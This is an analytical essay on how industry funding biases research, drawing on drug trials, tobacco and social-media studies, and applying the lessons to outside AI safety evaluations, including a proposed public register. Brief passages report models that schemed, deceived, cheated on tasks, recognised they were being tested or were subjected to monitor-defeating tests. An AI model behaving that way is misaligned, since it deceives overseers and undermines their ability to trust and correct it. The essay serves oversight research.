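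The sponsor's next opportunity to influence the result is in deciding what counts as success. Many drug trials, called noninferiority trials, are designed to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, and the researchers must decide how much worse is acceptable. Heres and colleagues criticised trials that accepted a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of its competitor's effect. Such wide margins make it hard for a trial to fail. In Flacco's sample, 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials designed to show noninferiority or equivalence had favourable results.

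AI developers make similar decisions when they set the threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous. If a company promises extra safeguards for a model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, it doesn't have to add them for a model that completes 45%. A small test can also favour the company. If only a few people try to plan a biological experiment with a model's help, the results may show no statistically significant benefit even when the model helps a lot, and the company can report that it found no evidence of danger.

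Analysts can still affect the result after the data are in. When patients leave a drug trial early, researchers can count only those who stayed or use each departed patient's last score. Heres and colleagues warned that authors may present whichever analysis gives the better answer. AI evaluators face a similar choice when a model refuses a task, cheats or crashes. METR's work on GPT-5.4 showed that excluding dubious successes can cut an estimate by more than half. Averages can also hide danger. If a model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

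The last choice is how to summarise the findings. Heres and colleagues found that trial reports often gave details of results that favoured the sponsor and mentioned others in a brief sentence at the end, if at all, and that abstracts were often highly selective. Far more people read an abstract than a full report, and probably far more read the paragraph about an outside evaluation in a developer's system card than the evaluator's own report. The developer's paragraph may give a different impression from that report even if the evaluator chose every test itself.

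Drug trials are an imperfect comparison, because drug companies often do much of the work themselves. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, an analysis of statin trials, found that only 20 of 95 industry-funded papers disclosed the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper. The closest match in AI is therefore the developers' own testing, which accounts for most of the evaluations in published system cards. An outside evaluator that controls its methods and report should be less exposed to these problems.

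### What happens when people work for a client

An evaluator with full control of a test still has to make judgements, and these may favour whoever the evaluator works for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments to test whether people can set aside a client's interests when they have good reason to, and reported them in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

The first involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five hypothetical cases in which a company proposed an aggressive way of presenting its accounts and the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group. This difference appeared even though the client was imaginary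 and the auditors didn't have to justify their answers to it. They also had reason to be strict, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Some of the auditors worked out the correct accounting themselves before they saw the company's version, but this made no significant difference to how often they approved that version. This suggests that asking evaluators to form their own view before reading the developer's may not remove bias.

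The second experiment tested whether paying people for accuracy would reduce bias. The researchers recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients, then gave the researchers a private estimate of what the company was worth. They could earn an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors. The clients never saw the estimates, so the agents had nothing to gain from a biased one. Yet the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

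Some agents received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could receive future business if the client chose to give it. The form of pay had no significant effect on the private estimates, though with only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The hope of future business did seem to affect the advice that clients saw. Only 17% of the agents who could receive it endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and most of the revisions they suggested were even more favourable to the client.

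The agents knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, every agent received the same fixed fee, but the gap remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than those who did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

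*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

The experiments with buyers and sellers probably exaggerate the danger for AI evaluators. The agents had to argue for one side before judging the matter impartially, the stakes were a few dollars, and they had no professional reputation to protect. They resemble METR less than they resemble a consultancy that tests a developer's models while helping it win customers. The auditors' task is closer to an evaluator's, and the gap there was eight percentage points.

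For AI, the most useful result may be that the auditors were stricter when they thought they were working for an investor. Banning fees would not necessarily have the same effect, because an unpaid evaluator who spends months among a developer's staff may come to see the developer as the client. A paid evaluator who reports to a regulator or an insurer might not come to see the developer that way.

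### Whether AI evaluations show the same bias

Outside evaluators have published findings unfavourable to developers. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Other unfavourable findings include METR's account of defeating Anthropic's monitoring, CAISI's hijacking of ChatGPT Agent and Apollo's evidence that GPT-5.5 recognised that it was being tested.

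These cases prove that access to a developer's models does not silence every critic. They can't show how large the bias is, because a biased field also produces some unfavourable findings. In drug research, three of the 30 abstracts that Heres and colleagues rated went against the sponsor, as did 24 of the 303 recent trials funded only by industry. A list of only those results could make the field look independent.

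Published cases also omit any findings that evaluators left unpublished, and such omissions were a serious problem in drug research. The cases that are published may be the ones that harm the developer least. Apollo's warning, for example, was about an early version of Claude Opus 4, so by the time the public read it, Anthropic could present the problem together with its response. There is also usually no record of what an evaluator without ties to the developer would have concluded about the same model.

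To measure the bias, researchers would need to compare two groups of evaluations, one in which the evaluator had a tie to the developer, such as a fee, and one in which it had none. Suppose that 60% of the evaluations without ties are favourable to the developer and that the bias is as large as in Cochrane's review. The other group would then be favourable 1.27 times as often, or 76.2% of the time. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of evaluations needed in each group is:

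n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.762 × 0.238) ÷ (0.762 − 0.60)² ≈ 126

The first bracket contains the standard values for those two error rates. The second measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference the study is meant to detect. Two groups of 126 require 252 evaluations, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found only about 166 by outside organisations. Even if these split evenly, with 83 in each group, the study would miss a bias of this size almost four times in ten.

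The number needed is probably higher. The 60% figure is an assumption, and if 40% of the evaluations without ties were favourable, the same ratio would require about 330 evaluations in each group. The formula also counts every evaluation as separate evidence, although the same few organisations carry out many of them with the same staff and methods. If each evaluator contributed five evaluations, and results from the same evaluator had a modest correlation of 0.2, the number needed in each group would rise by a factor of 1.8, from 126 to about 227.

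Researchers would also have to agree on what "favourable" means. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI model's high score on a hacking test may both alarm regulators and impress customers. The safest approach would be to define a favourable result for each kind of test in advance, then have people rate the reports without knowing who paid for them, as the physicians did with "Drug A" and "Drug B".

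A larger sample would not settle whether some developers have better products. Companies that are more careful about safety may also pay for more outside testing, which would make paid evaluations look favourable even without bias. Companies may instead hire outsiders mainly to test their most dangerous models, which would hide real bias. Comparing evaluations of the same model, as Nejstgaard and colleagues did with similar drug trials, would avoid much of this problem and might require fewer evaluations. An evaluator with no ties to the developer could repeat a paid evaluator's tests after the model's release, if the developer keeps the same version available and the paid evaluator describes the tests in enough detail.

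## How industry money shapes which questions are asked

A sponsor can affect what the public knows without changing the result of any study. If it funds research on only some questions, those questions will eventually have many more answers than the rest. Checking individual studies for bias won't reveal the problem, because each of them may be sound.

### How honest studies can mislead

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose views or methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. Suppose 100 researchers are studying a harmful product. Fifty run long studies, which detect the harm 80% of the time, and fifty run short studies, which detect it 20% of the time. If each researcher does one study, 50 of the 100 studies find harm. If the manufacturer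 gives everyone who runs short studies enough money to do three, 70 of 200 studies find harm. The share falls from 50% to 35%, although nobody has changed a method or misreported a result. The funded researchers also have more publications, which helps them win promotion and pass on their methods.

A company can also pay for good research into other causes of the harm, a practice Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Coca-Cola has funded a lot of research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Such work can be accurate and useful, but people who hear mostly about exercise may worry less about sugar.

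Companies can even benefit from independent research, by promoting the studies that happen to support their position. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing. The paper models how beliefs spread through a network of people and concludes that the tobacco industry's strategy, which combined selective sharing with publishing only the favourable results of its own research, could in principle be very effective.

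### The tobacco industry's research programmes

In December 1953, the heads of America's leading tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the growing medical evidence against cigarettes. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine* reports that John W. Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, joined them. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

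In 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. In it, they called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares how tobacco and technology companies fund universities, notes that the tobacco companies privately accepted the studies linking smoking to cancer.

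The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its stated purpose was to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar industry had founded a similar body in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director.

By 1986, the Council had provided more than $130 million for research and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Distinguished scientists advised it, and much of the research was good. But Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They preferred research on the basic science of cancer or on other possible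 causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. A scientist with one of these grants could do excellent work on tumours without testing the sponsor's product. The grants were also useful in court. In 1990, jurors in a Mississippi liability case saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.

From 1966, the industry's lawyers made many of the Council's funding decisions directly. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes "special projects" that lawyers helped to select, design and publicise, and on which the Council spent at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson explained that one aim was to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry. Law firms also paid for research themselves, including work on genetic factors in lung disease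 and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects, according to *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of internal documents, some of them from an anonymous source.

By the 1980s, the companies were also worried about evidence that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers. In 1988, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its mission statement mentioned tobacco smoke until the Center deleted those words in 1992.

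A scientific board reviewed some of the Center's grant proposals, and tobacco executives reviewed the rest. Of the projects funded through the board, 70% dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of those the executives approved concerned second-hand smoke. Most of the executives' projects measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than whether it made them ill. Bero suggests that the industry may have wanted these figures to support its claim that people inhaled too little to be harmed. Between 1989 and 1993, the Center awarded $11.2 million through the board and $4 million through the executives.

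A congressional subcommittee found that one of the Center's studies, which witnesses had used to argue against smoking restrictions, contained altered and fabricated data. But the choice of topics would have helped the companies even if every researcher had been honest.

Both organisations closed in 1998 under a legal settlement with 46 US states. Two years later, Philip Morris started a research programme structured much like the Center, and three of its six scientific advisers had ties to the Center. Each of these bodies had respected advisers and some form of peer review, which can improve the quality of individual projects, but the companies still controlled which questions received money.

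### Reviews of passive smoking

Policymakers and doctors often read review articles instead of the original studies, so an industry can gain a lot from sympathetic reviewers. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the researchers expected to find. The assessors and one of the researchers then classified its conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted a reviewer as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the reviewer had received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

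Thirty-nine of the reviews that Barnes and Bero examined concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of them. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, a tie to the industry was the only factor that predicted a finding of no harm (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

Odds are the ratio of how often something happens to how often it doesn't. If 10% of unaffiliated authors found no harm, their odds would be 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 88.4 would make the odds for affiliated authors about 9.8 to 1, so about 91% of them would find no harm. That would make them about nine times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times. Even at the low end of the interval, the share would be about 65%.

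Barnes and Bero could not tell whether the money had changed the review authors' minds or whether the companies had sought out people who already doubted the danger. The distinction matters little to a policymaker who reads the reviews. A careful reader also could not have spotted the industry's reviews by looking for poor methods, because an article's quality did not predict its conclusion.

### Evidence from other industries

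In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas in different fields. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. Seven used internal company documents to trace how industries had reshaped whole fields around topics that helped their legal and political positions. The other ten asked researchers about their experiences. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied research with commercial uses, according to the University of Sydney (2018). Researchers disagreed about what role industry should have, and those who had accepted its money tended to hold different opinions from those who had not.

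*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in Fabbri's work on food companies, 40% of the research projects the companies sponsored concerned a lack of physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed food.

Some researchers have found no significant skew in academic agendas from commercial ties. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* describes this disagreement and criticises the evidence on both sides because much of it comes from interviews and surveys, and researchers may not notice what has influenced them. A company's preference for commercial topics is also not a problem in itself. A drug company's focus on drugs does little damage if someone else pays for research on diet and exercise.

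### Industry ties in AI and social media research

Abdalla and Abdalla counted the ties between technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company during their careers. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 out of 33 when the count included past jobs and funding for graduate study.

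These figures are mainly of historical interest, since they cover publications only up to April 2020. They also leave out 118 professors whose funding was unclear. In the paper's own tables, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on AI had direct company funding, which is also 58%. This weakens the suggestion that companies were targeting ethics researchers in particular. Companies seem to have been funding AI research in general, though this still gave them some influence over what the ethics researchers worked on.

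Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found much lower figures by counting papers instead of people. They examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of their data. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Both results can be true, because a professor who once had a company grant may write dozens of papers without one. The lower figures also omit any support that authors did not acknowledge. Industry-funded papers have more influence than their number suggests, since 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no listed funding.

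Neither study shows whether company money changes which topics researchers choose within a field. The best recent evidence on that comes from social media research, where academics also depend on companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment linking the authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified them from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

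Only 21% of the authors had any of these ties, and the top 10% of authors had 79% of the total years of company support. Ties were common among the editors who decided what to publish. Of the papers with an academic editor, just over a third had an editor with a recent industry tie.

The researchers sorted the papers into five topics according to the sources they cited. If companies had no preference among topics, about half of the papers in each would have had industry ties. Three topics fitted this pattern, but ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Studies of users who share false headlines treat those users as the problem, but research on the platform might find fault with the company's design.

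Companies may have steered researchers away from platform design, or they may have funded people who were already interested in users. Academics who distrust the platforms may also have refused their money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. Their search probably also missed many ties to companies, because when they checked the records against editors' CVs, they could find only 14% of the years of company funding in public sources.

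### What developers' grants are for

AI developers' descriptions of their safety programmes suggest which questions they want answered. The Alignment Project, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped to fund, and OpenAI's early-access programme for researchers both focus on dangers in the model, which better training or testing might fix. Proposals to study whether developers keep their safety promises, or whether competition makes them release models too soon, would fit less easily.

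Developers have good reasons to fund technical work. They understand it, they can use the results, and it may well prevent accidents. Governments and philanthropists can pay for research on the other questions, and sometimes do, as with METR's Frontier Risk Report.

Whether this division of labour works depends partly on how many researchers there are. If plenty of qualified people are looking for work, a company's grant adds research on one topic without taking any from another. But METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even with ample donations. In a field with so few people, a developer that offers funding, access to unreleased models and perhaps a job will draw some of them away from questions that nobody in the industry wants to fund.

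### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Guardino and Daynard write in *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"* that tobacco companies often either failed to do safety research or did it and failed to tell doctors and the public. Philip Morris, for example, bought a German laboratory in 1970 to study second-hand smoke in animals, and its executives decided which results to release. Bero reports that they held back evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale.

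Several AI developers have publicised dangers in their own products, which no tobacco company of the 1950s did in its advertisements. Anthropic published Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI published its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

Abdalla and Abdalla accept that their analogy between technology and tobacco companies is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, but few would say the same of cigarettes, and the harm technology companies do is harder to trace to a product. They also don't claim that the companies set out to influence academics. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because courts forced the industry to release millions of internal documents, and no similar collection exists for AI.

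Documents leaked from technology companies are less reassuring than the companies' public reports. Google told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, according to internal documents cited by Abdalla and Abdalla. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including in its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. These cases show that a company can publish some of its risks and still withhold others. But they mostly concern other products and older research, so they don't establish that developers are hiding the results of current safety tests.

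A closer parallel is tobacco research on what to do about the known dangers of smoking. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes a former US National Cancer Institute programme whose main goal was to develop a safe cigarette. The institute invited tobacco companies to help plan the work because they had expertise it lacked. More recently, researchers have argued over whether smokers should switch to less harmful products, such as e-cigarettes. Hendlin et al. (2019) found that articles without industry funding were evenly divided on this approach, while industry-funded articles strongly favoured it.

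An AI developer can be frank about a danger and still prefer remedies that let it keep building more capable models, such as better tests and safer training, to limits on development. If developers mostly fund research that helps them keep building, policymakers may find many studies on how to make the next model safer and very few on whether to delay it, even if everyone involved is sincere.

The AI industry can benefit when governments wait for more research before regulating. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that called for more evidence before governments pass strict AI laws. Five of that article's seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company affiliations that it did not disclose. These affiliations don't prove the article wrong, and better evidence often does lead to better laws, but the same companies control much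 of the data needed to settle the question.

Lists of successful grants are weak evidence of whether developers are skewing AI safety research, since a topic may be missing because nobody proposed it. Rejected applications would be more informative. If developers turned down strong proposals about their own conduct while accepting weaker ones about model behaviour, that would be good evidence that they were selecting by topic. If they received hardly any proposals about their own conduct, researchers may already have learned not to submit them.

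## Withheld results in drug trials, and the remedies tried

A company can pay for fair tests of its product and still mislead people by publishing only the results it likes. Outsiders usually can't measure this because they don't know how many studies the company has withheld. Drug trials are the main exception, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has files on many trials that never appeared in a journal.

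To use a trial to get a drug approved, a company must first register the trial with the FDA and describe exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results of that analysis and supply the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check. The company therefore can't leave a failed trial out of its application or pick a new measure of success after seeing the results. Medical journals had no equivalent rules until the 2000s.

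### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in journals

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with published journal articles. The files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

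The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug beat a placebo on the measure chosen in advance. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

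Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those appeared positive, including 11 that the FDA had not judged positive. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when 38 of the 74 (51%) had. If the journals had described the same 51 trials as the FDA did, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from the unpublished trials and half from the 11 that their authors recast as positive.

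In each of those 11 trials, the drug failed on the main measure, and the article presented another, positive result as if it were the main one. Two of the articles mentioned the failure less prominently, and nine left it out.

The selective reporting also made the antidepressants look more effective. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and the placebo divided by how much patients' results vary. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's complete data, but by less than doctors would have concluded from the journals.

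*Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found 32 without an article of their own. Nine of these were unpublished, and the other 23 appeared only in papers that combined several trials. Two trials of the drug duloxetine appeared in 44 and 36 such papers. Only 12% of the combined papers examined whether the drug worked better than a placebo, which was the question the trials were designed to answer. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had published a trial even though readers could not find out that the drug had failed.

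Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit their negative trials or journals had rejected them. Some companies replied that they put results on their own websites and listed unpublished trials in public registries, Medical News Today reports. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* quotes Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as saying that a third of the trials the journal published in 2003 had negative results. Rejection by journals would not easily explain the 11 recast trials, though, because authors normally decide which result to lead with.

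### The Dong and Olivieri cases

Sponsors have sometimes openly tried to stop publication. In the late 1980s, Boots Pharmaceuticals paid for a study in which Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the company's thyroid drug, Synthroid, with cheaper versions. Boots expected Synthroid to prove superior, according to *Generic form of Synthroid offers new choice* (1997), but the study of 22 women found no significant differences between the products.

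Dong's contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She finished the study in 1990, and Boots delayed publication for the next seven years, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases. Boots maintained that the study was badly flawed, and its employees published their own critical analysis of the data. But the manufacturer had approved the design by February 1988, according to the law firm Alexander Law. Dong, Hauck and colleagues published the study as *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (1997) after Knoll, which by then made Synthroid, agreed not to sue. Synthroid dominated a US market worth $600 million a year, according to The Pharma Letter's *generic and branded thyroid drugs equal*, so each year of delay was valuable to its manufacturer.

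Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, with support from its manufacturer, Apotex. In 1996 she concluded the drug was losing its effect in some patients and decided to tell them. Apotex ended the trials and threatened legal action if she broke a confidentiality agreement. She later came to believe the drug could also damage the liver, and published her concerns in 1998. Apotex replied that her data didn't support her conclusions and that other specialists considered the drug safe and effective. Regulators in Europe and the US have since approved deferiprone for some patients who can't rely on other treatments.

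Olivieri may have been too pessimistic about the drug, and Dong's study may have had weaknesses. Other scientists could only judge that after reading the results. In both cases, a company with a financial interest in a scientific disagreement used a contract to try to settle it.

### What research contracts allowed

Many researchers sign similar terms, though few end up in a public fight with a sponsor. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials in Denmark from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints on publication. None of the published papers mentioned these terms. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in another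 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. They found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

*Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) describes how a Danish drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and formally accused them of scientific misconduct. But other researchers found much the same elsewhere. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda and colleagues (2016) studied trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to reject papers or to review them. A right to review is much weaker than a veto, so companies couldn't necessarily suppress the results of all these trials. Disclosures in the published papers were also unreliable. In 25 cases, the authors suggested that they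 had been free to publish, but 18 of the protocols contained restrictions.

The terms had changed little by 2012 and 2013. For *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues obtained documents for 42 Danish trials from that period. They found constraints on publication in 29 of the 32 trials fully sponsored by companies. In 13 of the 42, the trial's researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments on their papers. None of the consent forms told patients about these terms, though many people join trials because they want to contribute to medical knowledge.

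American medical schools described stricter standards. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the administrators who negotiate trial contracts and got answers from 107 of 122 schools. According to Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship*, more than 85% said they would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. They disagreed about less obvious forms of control. Half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 40% would not. About a quarter would let the sponsor insert its own statistical analyses, nearly half would refuse, and the rest were unsure.

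Mello and colleagues worried that sponsors could take their trials to the most permissive schools, although it would be hard for outsiders to tell which schools those were. Robert Freedman, the incoming editor of the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, was reassured that most schools had similar standards. He was more concerned about commercial research contractors, which generally have no board of trustees to set contract policy. The survey recorded what administrators said they would accept, while the Danish and Swiss researchers read the documents themselves.

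### Rules from journal editors

In September 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would reject papers on trials in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Researchers could cite this policy when negotiating with sponsors, because a company that insisted on a veto over publication could lose the chance to publish in a leading journal.

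Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 medical schools on whether their contracts met the new standard. At the typical school, only 1% of agreements gave authors independent access to all the data from a multi-centre study, Duke Health reported. The figure was 50% for schools that coordinated such studies. California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds* quotes the conclusion that institutions had "largely" ignored the editors' recommendations. But the survey was early. It ran from November 2001 to January 2002, according to Relias Media, so many of the contracts must have predated the rule. The schools' answers to Mello a few years later were more encouraging, but the Danish trials of 2012 and 2013 suggest that many companies kept their restrictions.

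The rule also does nothing about trials that nobody submits to a journal, because it only lets journals reject papers whose authors lacked control of their data.

### Registries and reporting laws

Registration deals with that problem by creating a public record of a trial before anyone knows the results. The US government opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 the journal editors said they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the number of registrations rose by 73% in five months of 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required a public database of results, so companies had to make results available whether or not a journal published them.

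Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier study with four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials, 15 positive and 15 negative. Journals accurately reported all the positive trials and seven of the negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

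That is a large improvement, but the sample is small. Five of the six trials that remained unpublished were for one drug, vilazodone, so a different decision by one company could have changed the result considerably. Registration may also not be the only cause. The 2022 paper points out that antidepressant manufacturers had faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden results, which might have been enough to change their behaviour.

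Governments have been reluctant to enforce the reporting law, which sets fines for sponsors that don't report results on time. By early 2022, the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in these fines. Many journals that officially require advance registration still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

### University contract policies

Universities can refuse restrictive contracts on their researchers' behalf. After the dispute in Toronto, the university and its affiliated hospitals banned clauses allowing sponsors to suppress or censor results, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. Most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay publication only for a limited time, usually less than six months, so that they can remove their confidential information and apply for patents.

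Such policies protect researchers who would have little power to bargain with a large company alone, but they can't do much about pressure that isn't written into a contract. In a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists from around the time of the Toronto case, 20% had delayed publishing something by over six months. Of those, 28% had done so partly to slow the spread of results that they or a sponsor didn't want known. That is between 5% and 6% of all the scientists surveyed, including people who censored themselves. University policies also don't cover commercial contractors or independent non-profits. Most specialised AI evaluators are one or the other, so they have to negotiate for themselves.

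### Large heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence for registration comes from publicly funded research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

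Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished trials don't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that researchers in the earlier period could measure several things and emphasise whichever had improved, whereas a registered trial has to state its main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked positive, close to the earlier 57%. The exact figure depends on whether the two successful trials were among the twelve.

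But nobody assigned trials to be registered at random, and a lot else changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The institute also took a more direct part in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The researchers may have registered their main outcome before publishing, but most of them can't have done so before the trial began.

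Although the trials were publicly funded, companies had helped to pay for 23 of the 25 later ones or supplied the drugs, and all but two of those trials found no benefit. This suggests that company support need not produce a favourable result when a public body oversees the trial and its researchers have committed to a main outcome. It is weaker evidence about trials that companies run themselves.

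### A register for AI evaluations

If AI evaluations were listed in a public register before they were run, outsiders could count them. Someone who now reads five reassuring reports about a model cannot tell whether evaluators ran five tests or fifteen. If all fifteen were in the register, readers could see that ten reports were missing and ask about them.

Each entry would need to list the evaluator, the developer, the funder, the exact version of the model and which safeguards were switched on. It would also include the question being tested, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. As in a drug trial, the evaluator would need to choose one main measure in advance, so that nobody could lead with a more convenient one later.

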